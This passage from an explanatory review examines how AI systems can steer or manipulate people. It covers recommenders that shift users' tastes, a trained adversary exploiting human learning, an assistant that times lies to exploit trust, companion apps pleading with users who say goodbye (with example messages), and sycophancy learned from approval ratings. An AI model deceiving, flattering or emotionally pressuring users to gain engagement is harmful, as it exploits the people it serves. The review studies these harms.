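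The simulations therefore resolve only part of zdgroff's question. They show that when a system can gain clicks by changing its users, a basic learning method can find out how without understanding people. The size of that gain on a real platform depends on how much recommendations change people and how much more those people then click. The experiments on X and Facebook bear on the first factor and found small or undetectable shifts. There is hardly any evidence on the second. If real users behave like the simulated user whose clicks rise from 0.50 to 0.51, tampering will gain clicks only for a system that plans far ahead, and serving present tastes will nearly always work better.

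Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), builds on the user tampering work. Sparr gave simulated recommenders rewards designed to encourage them to manipulate users' political beliefs. He says the thesis isn't meant to prove that tampering is happening now, or even that current user models and algorithms make it possible.

### Reinforcement learning in real recommenders

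Some companies use the kind of training that led these simulated systems to change their users. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite two papers from Facebook, one from 2018 on Horizon, its platform for applying reinforcement learning, and one from 2020 on controlling how often it delivers products to users. A user called Flodorner pointed out to zdgroff that Facebook had at least experimented with using deep Q-learning to decide on notifications. Flodorner thought this choice of method suggested at least some short-term planning, but couldn't tell whether a short-sighted method would have worked just as well. Carroll and colleagues say that further work led by YouTube and Meta has significantly improved real-world performance.

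Optimising over a longer period may also be better for users in the case of notifications. Given the year-long drop in engagement that Narayanan reported, a system that maximises clicks over a year would learn to pester people less than one that maximises today's clicks. A long horizon can reward a system for polarising users, but it also penalises the system for driving them away, and which effect is larger depends on the users.

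Newer recommenders borrow heavily from language models, but this doesn't by itself make them optimise over a longer period. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes a model that generates a list of videos much as a language model generates words. Kuaishou trains it partly by reinforcement learning, but mainly rewards it for proposing videos that another model predicts the user will like, rather than for what the user watches next month. In January 2026 X published code for a feed that runs on a network adapted from the language model Grok-1. The network predicts how likely a user is to like, reply to or share each post, and the system then adds up the weighted predictions, as Facebook's formula did in 2018.

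Outsiders therefore can't tell much about whether a company's system has an incentive to change people from the fact that it uses reinforcement learning or a language model. They would need to know how far ahead the rewards extend, how long the company runs its A/B tests, and whether anyone checks for changes in users' tastes when a new version wins.

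## A small neural network trained to steer people's choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested a steering system on real people rather than simulated users, who change in whatever way researchers have programmed. They recorded people playing simple games, trained one small neural network to imitate the players, and trained another to steer the imitation. The steering network then influenced new human players in all three games they tried. It had no language and no knowledge of anything outside the game.

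### From recorded play to a trained adversary

The researchers first trained a recurrent neural network on records of people playing with nothing trying to steer them. It learned to predict a player's next move from their last move, the reward it earned, and what was on the screen. This type of network also carries a summary of the past from each step to the next. *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* gives the summary's size as ten numbers for the choice task, eight for the attention task and three for the trust game. By a rough count, the whole network had a few hundred adjustable numbers, while a large language model has billions.

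They then froze the imitation and trained the adversary against it by reinforcement learning. The adversary decided what the player would see or earn next, and it scored whenever the imitation did what the researchers wanted. Training maximised the adversary's total score over a whole game, not just the next move. The researchers used the imitation because training took hundreds of thousands of steps, and people play too slowly for that.

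Finally, the researchers recruited new players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. In the choice task and the trust game, the imitation network ran in the background without making any moves. It updated its summary after each of the player's moves, and the adversary used that summary to choose what to do next. The researchers had finished training the machine before these players arrived, although a 2021 news release from CSIRO, the Australian science agency where Dezfouli worked, gives the impression that it learned people's weaknesses as they played.

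### Two squares and fifty rewards

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, designed the choice task for a competition to find the best way to bias people's choices. A player chooses between two options 100 times and learns after each choice whether it earned a reward. Dezfouli and colleagues used a left and a right square as the options, and each reward was a smiley face worth one cent.

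The adversary was trained to get the player to choose one particular square, the target, as often as possible. Before each choice, it set whether each square would give a reward. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the 100 trials, so it couldn't succeed simply by putting more rewards on the target.

The researchers trained the imitation on data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target 70% of the time on average. They compared this with the 50% one might expect when both squares hold the same number of rewards. This baseline is theoretical because they did not test a control group on randomly placed rewards.

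To see how the adversary steered choices, the researchers ran it against the imitation and looked at where it placed the rewards. It usually began by rewarding the target repeatedly. Once the player had settled there, it placed the other square's rewards on trials when the player was unlikely to choose that square, which they call "burning" the rewards. It also rewarded the target less often, because players kept choosing it anyway, and saved those rewards for later. If the player strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often. One simulated player tended to try the other square once, get nothing and go back. The adversary placed a reward on the other square just after each of these visits.

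This works because players see only whether the square they chose gave a reward. Suppose, with invented figures, that a player is 90% likely to choose the target on half of 100 trials and 50% likely on the rest. On average, the player chooses the target 70 times and the other square 30 times. The adversary must place 25 rewards on each square. If it places them all on the first kind of trial, the player finds an average of 22.5 of the target's rewards but only 2.5 of the other square's. The target then seems to give a reward 32% of the time (22.5 ÷ 70) and the other square 8% (2.5 ÷ 30).

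A player who then prefers the target is reasoning sensibly from what they have seen. Most people stop checking an option that rarely gives a reward, which is a good habit as long as the rewards don't depend on when they check. The adversary learned to exploit this habit without any concept of it, because placing rewards in this way raised its score.

However, what the network learned was specific to people. The researchers also trained an adversary against simulated players that used Q-learning, the basic learning method described earlier, and tested each adversary on the other's opponent.

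| Trained to steer | Tested on | Target chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | Real people | 70% |
| Imitation of people | Imitation of people | 76.4% |
| Imitation of people | Simulated Q-learners | 55.2% |
| Simulated Q-learners | Simulated Q-learners | 73.4% |
| Simulated Q-learners | Imitation of people | 58.1% |

Each adversary was much weaker against players it hadn't trained for. Dan and Loewenstein had found the same in simulations, where reward schedules designed for the wrong kind of player achieved only 52% or 53%. A steering system can evidently be very simple, but it needs a good model of the behaviour it steers, or another source of that knowledge.

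### A hand-written rule that did as well

Two doctoral students supplied that knowledge themselves and won the competition. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes their entry, a set of rules with no neural network and no training. The rules first rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, every fourth and every fifth, so that the player kept noticing a pattern and working out how it had changed. Choosing the other option interrupted the pattern. The rules mostly placed that option's rewards on trials when the player was about to collect one from the target, or left them until the end.

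Players chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost the same as with Dezfouli and colleagues' network. The two results come from separate groups of people, so they don't establish that the methods are equally good, but they make it hard to argue that the network had found a strategy that people couldn't devise. According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account of the work by one of the students, the idea came from colleagues who tested earlier versions and kept saying they had figured out the logic. The students' best fixed schedule, which didn't react to the player, reached about 64%. If the samples are comparable, most of the effect above 50% requires no information about the individual.

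Clever designers or training on enough data can therefore produce a simple program that steers people in this game. The network matters mainly because it shows that nobody has to think of the tactic in advance. Dezfouli and colleagues specified the goal and the limits, and the network learned in training how to hide the rewards.

Players lost very little by being steered. Under the hand-written rule they collected about 25 rewards on average, the same as expected from choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28, while the rest collected 24.6, a difference worth about three cents.

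### Errors in an attention task

Dezfouli and colleagues' other two games involve different weaknesses. In the go/no-go task, people see 350 shapes in quick succession and must press the space bar for one kind of shape but hold back for another. The "press" shape appears on 90% of trials, so pressing becomes automatic. The adversary tries to cause as many mistakes as possible, but it can change only the order of the shapes and has no information about the person playing.

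The researchers trained the imitation on 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order, then tested the adversary on 139 others. People made 11.7 errors on average with the adversary's order and 9.5 with a random one. The adversary put more of the "hold back" shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake, but it didn't bunch them all together, which would probably have made people more cautious.

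That is 23% more errors, though the system could only change the order of the shapes. The evidence is a little weaker than a randomised trial would give, because the people who saw a random order apparently did the task earlier. The researchers also left out anyone who made 32 or more errors, which may have removed some of the people the adversary affected most.

### Building trust and using it up

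In the trust game, a person played the investor and the adversary played the trustee for ten rounds. In each round the investor received 20 units of money and could send any part of it to the trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the trustee could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled sum. Each unit the person earned was worth one cent.

The researchers trained one adversary to earn as much as possible over the ten rounds and another to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. They trained the model that imitated human investors on the choices of 232 people who had faced a trustee that repaid at random. These people generally invested more after a generous repayment.

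An invented example shows how a trustee can profit from this habit. Suppose an investor sends 10 units in the first round, then 16 after any round in which they got half back and 4 after any round in which they got nothing. A trustee that never repays earns 30 in the first round and 12 in each of the next nine, a total of 138. A trustee that returns half for nine rounds and keeps everything in the last earns 15 + (8 × 24) + 48 = 255. A system trained to maximise only the current round's earnings would never repay, so the optimisation horizon matters here, as it did in the simulated recommenders.

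The money-maximising adversary started with high repayments, returning up to 75% to encourage investors who began cautiously. It then cut repayments sharply and repaid nothing in the last round. In tests on 209 people, it earned significantly more than the random trustee or the fair adversary. The fair adversary, tested on 155 people, produced a significantly smaller gap in earnings than either of the other two. It also repaid generously at first to encourage larger investments, because if an investor sends less than 5 units, the trustee ends up with less than the investor even if it keeps everything.

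### Later work

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no direct replications of these experiments. Other researchers have used parts of the method, and *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to extending it. In that study, 25 teams of three students answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant. After discussing each question, team members divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whom they trusted, and the team scored the points it had given to whoever was right. For ten rounds, the assistant was correct 75% of the time. For the other fifteen, it timed its lies to do the most damage, using a model of how the team's trust would respond.

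Like the trustee, this assistant had to be honest often enough to keep the trust that made its lies effective. When it lied, it backed a wrong answer from the player who had been most accurate so far. Musaffar and colleagues report that the attack harmed the teams, whether it modelled trust with a small neural network or with a simpler formula from psychology. But they measured the harm by comparing each team's scores before and after the attack began. An assistant that lied at random would also have lowered the scores, so the comparison doesn't show how much the planning added. The teams also trusted the assistant less as its mistakes accumulated.

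The same training method can also help people. *Cognitive Exoskeleton* (2025) describes a system that trains a simulated user, then uses it to train a second program that guides real users' behaviour. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) uses small recurrent networks as stand-ins for human players to judge how human-like language models are, but it doesn't test steering.

### Whether the players were manipulated

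The choice task fits most definitions of manipulation fairly well, because the influence was hidden and depended on a predictable weakness in how people learn. Someone who thinks manipulation must bypass a person's judgement might still object that the players used their judgement on misleading evidence, which is closer to deception. The attention task exploited a weakness more clearly, but it only made people press by mistake, without changing their beliefs or decisions.

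In the trust game, the investors could see every repayment, and only the adversary's later behaviour was hidden from them. Confidence tricksters commonly use the same strategy. The fair adversary is harder to classify, because it used early generosity in much the same way to bring about an equal split. This would not count as manipulation if the definition requires harm, but it might if the definition is based on the method.

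In all three games, the researchers chose the goal and rewarded the adversary for reaching it, so the manipulation was intended. The study therefore supports Chollet's scenario, in which someone decides how people should behave and a simple system works out how to get them to do it. It gives less support to the claim that a system rewarded only for engagement will start manipulating people without anyone intending it.

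### From a game to a commercial app

In the CSIRO release, Dezfouli called the research "theoretical" but its implications "potentially quite staggering". Whether they are depends on how closely commercial apps resemble the games. The adversary controlled everything players could learn about the squares, and the players were paid workers with little reason to leave. An app's users, by contrast, can ask a friend, look at a competitor or close the app.

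People also had no stake in whether they pressed left or right in the games, so getting them to press left 70% of the time is weak evidence of how easily they could be steered on a purchase or a vote. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that their effect might shrink outside the laboratory. They cite an analysis of "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented, which found an average effect of only 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for the tendency to publish positive results, compared with 1.16 for their rule in the game. They also point out that they chose many of the rule's details arbitrarily, so a better-tuned version might have a larger effect.

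It also isn't clear how long such effects last. Dezfouli and colleagues measured behaviour only during the game. *Rooted in Choice*, a post about people's stable leanings towards one option over another, reports that feedback changed these leanings only temporarily. An app would have to keep renewing the effect, which it could do if people opened it every day.

A company would have some advantages over the researchers. Their imitation of human players learned from ordinary play, and they warn that it may predict poorly in the unusual situations an adversary creates. They suggest testing the adversary on people, retraining the imitation on the results, and repeating. Large platforms could do this through their routine retraining and A/B tests. An app also wouldn't have to spread its rewards evenly, as the adversary had to.

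The adversary also had far fewer options than a recommender, which chooses among millions of items. It had four possible moves per trial in the choice task and two in the attention task. The method would probably transfer more easily to narrower decisions, such as when to send a notification or offer a discount, which have few options and produce a measurable response within minutes or hours. A company that rewarded a system for purchases would also be giving it a specific behaviour to produce, as the researchers did. If it instead rewarded total activity over a month, the system would first have to discover which behaviour to encourage, with much slower feedback.

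## Companion chatbots built to keep people talking

The Tamagotchi, a toy from 1996, learned nothing, unlike the steering network in Dezfouli and colleagues' games, which learned from people's behaviour. Owners pressed buttons to feed and look after a baby alien on a small screen, and it died if they neglected it. Children and adults knew that it wasn't alive, but many grew very attached to it, as Karpas recounts in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026).

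Companion chatbots are programs that play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. They can also claim to need their users, in different words each time. One company has published figures showing that a small model trained on users' reactions kept people talking longer. Researchers have also found popular companion apps that plead with people who try to leave. Outsiders can't yet tell whether training on users' reactions causes the pleading.

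### A toy that needed feeding

The sociologist Sherry Turkle argued that objects like the Tamagotchi "push on our evolutionary buttons", because people naturally respond to anything that seems to need care. She thought people would believe a machine was alive and had a mind if it showed "tiny amounts" of intelligence, whether or not it understood anything. In her view, a machine's intelligence matters less than its apparent need for care.

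The Tamagotchi did little besides present its owner with needs to satisfy. Its designers decided that the alien would get hungry and could die, and the toy ran the same program for every owner, so the influence came from the designers. Calling this manipulation seems a stretch, because people bought the toy to look after something. Responsibility is harder to assign when a chatbot tells a user that it will be lonely without her, since its designers may never have written or thought of that sentence. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which deals with teenagers who rely too heavily on companion chatbots, advises designers not to imply that the AI has needs the user must satisfy.

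Many American state bills on chatbots would require regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), told Karpas that very few users believe they are talking to a person, and that knowing it's a machine doesn't change how they react. If she is right, such reminders leave most of the influence in place. They make the chatbot less covert but don't explain the reasons for its responses.

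### Choosing the reply most likely to get an answer

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made its chatbot more engaging. The chatbot ran on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The company first fine-tuned the model on novels and other literature, because ordinary conversation data had made it bland.

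A second model then judged the chatbot's replies. In most of the tests this reward model was a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million adjustable numbers. It learned from a collection of 50 million partial conversations, in which the company had recorded what users did after each reply. The researchers tried three signals that a reply had been engaging:

- the user kept talking afterwards;
- the user didn't press the button that asks for a different reply;
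- the user gave the reply a high star rating, which the app requested for 5% of replies.

When someone sent a message, GPT-J drafted four replies, the reward model scored each one, and the app sent the one with the highest score. This process didn't change GPT-J itself.

The simplest version of the first signal counts a chatbot's reply as engaging if the user answers it at all. Suppose a user writes that she is going to bed. If the chatbot wishes her good night and she leaves, its reply counts as a failure, but if it asks what she is hiding from it and she types "nothing, leave me alone", its reply counts as a success.

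The company compared these reward models with no reward model by giving them to separate groups of new users for thirty days.

| Reward model trained to predict that the user | Change in average conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Does both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 in 100 users had still been active without a reward model, a 30% rise would make it 13. The largest gain in conversation length across all of Chai's tests was 70%.

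The reward model that produced the longest conversations retained the fewest users. Requests for another reply are a crude measure of dissatisfaction, but using them brought more people back than trying to prolong the chat did. The margins of error are about ±4.5 points, so the gap between the last two retention figures could be due to chance. Still, conversation length was a poor proxy even for what the company wanted, and a company optimising over a month would have had some reason to avoid annoying people.

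The reward model covered only the next message or two, but when a new version lengthened conversations more than the previous best, the company's staff ran a thirty-day test of whether it also retained users. This ordinary commercial practice is the outer selection loop that Krueger and colleagues warned about.

Very little of the gain in conversation length came from using a more capable reward model. Making the model ten times larger added about 5 percentage points to the gain, while giving it ten times as much data added about 11. At least for models of this size, more data on what people respond to helped more than a better ability to interpret it.

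Irvine and colleagues report nothing about users' welfare, such as whether people slept less, felt less lonely or regretted the time they spent. They assume that people who find replies captivating will talk for longer and come back more often, and they treat both as signs that users are enjoying themselves. The paper reads like an unfinished draft by a company describing its own product, with an "X" in place of several numbers, though not in the results given here.

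### What the apps say to someone who is leaving

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied the moment when a user says goodbye. Across three sets of chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and the share was over half in very long conversations, so an app can often tell when someone is about to leave.

The researchers then audited six apps. In 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. Two of the researchers classified the replies, judging 59% of PolyBuzz's manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

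The average for the first five apps is 37.4%, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. Tangermann's *Harvard Research Uncovers the Emotional Tactics Behind AI Chatbots* gives 43%, probably from another version of the paper. De Freitas told Harvard's own news site, the Harvard Gazette, that the number was much larger than the team had expected (*‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, 2025). A language model and a fixed list supplied the user's side, so only the apps' replies were real, although the paper's summary calls these "real farewells". Long-term users might get more or fewer of these messages.

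To test whether the messages work, the researchers built a companion, Jessie, on GPT-4. In May 2025, they had 1,161 people chat with it for fifteen minutes and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with a neutral goodbye or with one of five manipulative messages from the audit, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

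| Tactic and example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent after the farewell | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Neglect: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
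| Fear of missing out: "I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint: "No, you're not going." | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |

A few audited replies (3%) simply ignored the farewell, and the experiments did not test that tactic.

Every manipulative message kept people talking longer than the neutral one did. The paper reports "up to 14×" more engagement, but this strongest effect looks smaller in absolute terms. People who heard that Jessie had one more thing to say stayed for 98 seconds, compared with 16 for those who got a neutral goodbye. They also had less reason to leave than a real user, because the researchers had told them when to say goodbye. But an extra minute or so at the end of every chat would add up on an app that people open daily.

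### Why people stayed

De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they had felt when Jessie replied. Curiosity explained much of the extra chatting when Jessie claimed to have something more to say. Anger explained some of it for all five messages, as when people wrote back to complain. Enjoyment and guilt did not explain it. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% contained polite replies. One participant answered Jessie's repeated pleas with "You have been more than enough", while another wrote "You can't stop me".

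In another experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" message worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so the tactic apparently doesn't need a relationship. The finding about guilt may not carry over to real use, because someone who has talked to the same companion for a year might feel guilty about leaving when a paid participant who had just met it wouldn't.

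Engagement is a flawed measure because angry replies can count towards it. By Chai's simplest label, a user who writes "are you threatening me?" has found the chatbot engaging. A company that tracks whether people return will see some of the damage, because the needy and controlling messages made people more inclined to drop the app. The "one more thing" message did not have this effect, so optimising over a longer period might remove the crudest tactics and keep the most effective one.

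People who read the message rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they didn't hold it against the company. This suggests something slightly different from what De Freitas told Karpas, which was that people are bad at noticing the tactic. Curiosity isn't obviously a weakness, and a friend who says "one more thing" at the door usually isn't manipulating anybody. The difference may be that the friend has something to say. The researchers had fixed Jessie's sentence in advance, so Jessie presumably had to invent the rest once the person replied.

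### Thirty-seven dark patterns

A dark pattern is an interface feature that tricks or pressures people into doing something that serves the company. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a CDT report by Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), lists 37 that could apply to chatbots. They include emotional appeals, settings that share data by default, rewards for logging in every day and pressure to buy upgrades.

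Joshi and colleagues collected patterns that other researchers had described in websites, games and other technology, removed those that did not fit chatbots, and looked for examples of the rest. Their total of 37 is therefore a count of things chatbots could do. They say they have no evidence of companies targeting users at vulnerable moments, and that nobody has yet seen a chatbot threaten to erase its memories of a user who won't pay. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* could give readers the impression that the researchers had caught chatbots doing all 37.

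Many examples of chatbots keeping people talking come from ordinary product design. Replika rewards people for logging in on consecutive days. ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break after a long session, but the button to keep chatting is large and black, while the option to stop is small text that reads "This was helpful". People designed those buttons, just as people designed the Tamagotchi to get hungry. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), which examined five popular companion apps, also found substantial dark patterns and game-like features in their interfaces.

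The chatbot's own words are harder to classify. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users say their companions ended every turn with a question. One man mentioned he felt a bit down, and talking about it made him feel better. His companion then asked him to describe the feeling further and offered to sweet-talk him for a while. A caring friend might do the same, but so might a program rewarded for each reply. Joshi and colleagues accept that the language model can produce such behaviour without anyone intending it, but point out that platforms differ, which suggests that design choices matter.

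### What users get from companions

Chai defends engagement by arguing that a social chatbot exists to entertain, so people who keep talking are getting what they came for. This is partly right, and some of the evidence of benefit comes from outside the companies. De Freitas and colleagues began studying farewells after finding that companions made people less lonely. Joshi and colleagues cite similar results, but also a study that linked heavy use to more loneliness.

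Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, interviewed 18 people living in the United States who used general chatbots such as ChatGPT for emotional support, and eight of them kept diaries for four weeks. Participants valued being able to talk immediately, cheaply and without being judged. One had given up on therapy because of the price. They also described dependency and one-sided validation, and several kept using the chatbots despite worrying about these effects. One wished they had a person to talk to instead, "but I don't". The study can't show how common these experiences are, because it involved a small group who already used chatbots every week, and users' accounts can't establish what the companies optimise for.

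People also grieve when companies take companions away. According to *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026), users called their companions "lobotomized" after Replika removed erotic role play in 2023, and some described Character.AI's ban on minors as "absolute hell". In July 2026 China began enforcing a ban on AI services "that lead to emotional dependence". Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* describes a woman who felt that losing her companion of nearly two years was like a breakup. Both valuable friendships and harmful dependence can cause this kind of distress when they end, so the distress doesn't show which one an app has produced.

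### Where the pleading comes from

De Freitas and colleagues leave open why the apps plead with people. A company may have optimised its chatbot for engagement, or its staff may have written hidden instructions telling it to be clingy. The model may also be imitating its training text. Lovers in fiction often beg each other to stay, and Chai trained its chatbot on novels. On Character.ai, users write the characters too, so a teenager may have designed a boyfriend character to be possessive.

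Imitation and optimisation can also combine. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers one goodbye in ten with a plea to stay because characters do so in the stories it learned from. If the company generates four drafts of each reply and sends the one its reward model scores highest, and a plea always outscores other replies, users will get a plea in 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% of cases. With sixteen drafts, the share rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%. Pleas can therefore become common without anyone deciding that the chatbot should plead.

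Two details of the audit count against optimisation as the main cause. The "one more thing" message worked far better than the others, so apps that had learned which replies keep people talking should use it most. It made up only 16% of the manipulative replies, while the most common tactic, telling people they were leaving too soon, was among the weakest. Chai, which is known to have ranked replies by engagement, also had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that used them. Neither point is decisive. Chai may have changed its methods after 2023, its rivals may optimise without publishing anything, and attached users may respond to guilt more than participants in an experiment do.

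The contrast with Flourish shows that companies can avoid these messages, but it doesn't explain how the others came to send them. High capability doesn't in itself make a chatbot try to stop users from leaving. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for companion chatbots, includes a conversation in which Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a far newer model than GPT-J, lets the user leave without protest, though that is a single example.

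More auditing from outside won't show how a chatbot acquired its habits. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of real conversations with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika to estimate how likely each was to respond in particular ways to users in particular vulnerable states. These estimates describe a chatbot's habits in detail, but they would be the same whether it learned those habits from novels or from engagement scores.

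Telling these causes apart requires changing one thing at a time. Someone with access could remove the hidden instructions and see whether the pleading stops, or run the same model with and without the reward model. If optimisation is responsible, pleas should become more common as the system chooses from more drafts, and the tactics that get the most replies should increase the most. Records of A/B tests would show whether staff noticed. A company that knows its app pleads with people and leaves it running is open to blame under Baron's standard of recklessness, whatever first caused the pleading.

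Outsiders could do much of this themselves for Chai's 2023 system, because the company published its models, code and data. They would need to send the chatbot a few thousand goodbyes, score its draft replies with the reward model, and count how often a plea to stay scores highest.

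## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Chai's system left its language model unchanged and picked the best of four drafts. The companies behind the large general-purpose chatbots use people's ratings to change the model itself. This can teach a model sycophancy, which means agreeing with users, flattering them or validating what they do at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. In experiments with much smaller models, training on approval has also produced models that lied and encouraged drug use.

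### How a slight preference becomes a habit

A language model first learns to predict text, and then its developers train it to give good answers. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare candidate replies and say which they prefer, and training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. In a common version, a second model learns to give each reply a reward r, chosen so that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is

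P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Suppose, with invented figures, that raters see pairs of equally accurate replies and pick the more flattering one 55% of the time. Flattery then adds ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.2 to a reply's reward. Developers usually add a penalty of strength β for drifting from the original model. The highest-scoring policy under that penalty multiplies the original odds of flattering by e^(0.2 ÷ β). If β is 0.1 and the original model flattered in half its replies, the new odds are about 7.4 to 1. A slight preference among raters, none of whom asked for flattery, would therefore produce a model that flatters in 88% of its replies.

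A rating is a proxy metric, like a click. Developers want replies that are true and useful, but a rater can report only what they think of a reply when they read it. The gap between the rating and the reply's real value is small if the reply is code that either runs or doesn't. But someone who asks whether to leave their husband may not know for years whether the advice was good, and by then nobody will connect the result with the reply. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem, and argue that companies should offer a mode trained for long-term wellbeing.

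Ratings may not be the only source of sycophancy. The text that models learn from contains plenty of flattery, and researchers haven't established how much sycophancy was already present before training on feedback.

### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025, when about 500 million people used the chatbot each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in training, several reward signals score a model's replies on whether they are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

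OpenAI has not published the weights, but invented ones show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a fifth of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, at 0.76 to 0.66. If it has half the weight, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.70. With the same scores from each signal, the flattering reply comes out ahead whenever the thumbs signal's weight is above 0.4.

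Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests of the model's behaviour and abilities, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model thought its behaviour felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about tone than sycophancy. OpenAI decided to release the version based on the users' reactions. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

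The update reached everyone by Friday 25 April. Users complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and it told one who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. More worryingly, OpenAI said the model was also validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. On Sunday night the company changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

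In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. In the second, it said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems in a model as a reason to block a launch, even when the A/B results were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to announce even subtle changes.

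OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. It has not published a comparison of the same model trained with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't check how much of the flattery came from that signal.

### What reporters and litigants added

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four said that the April version, known internally as HH, had stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate people. Staff had also opened a discussion channel about its sycophancy, which makes the warning sound more specific than in OpenAI's account.

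OpenAI therefore used approval to train this model and engagement to help choose it for release. This resembles the outer selection loop that Krueger and colleagues studied. It also complicates OpenAI's first remedy, because a user's decision to return the next day is a longer-term signal than a thumbs-up, and HH did well on both.

GG, the version that OpenAI restored, was also sycophantic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost its gains in maths, science and coding. Facebook could set the weight of the angry emoji to zero without changing the rest of its formula, but a language model's conversational style and mathematical ability depend on the same parameters, so restoring an earlier version removes good changes along with bad ones.

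Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The cases don't show that the chatbot caused the crises, and they span a much longer period than the few days that HH was in use. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but some of them would have been ill without a chatbot.

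GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating. Some users said they felt they had lost a friend. By October the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company tracks whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Most people who return may do so because they find it useful, but the return rate also rises when people come back for flattery.

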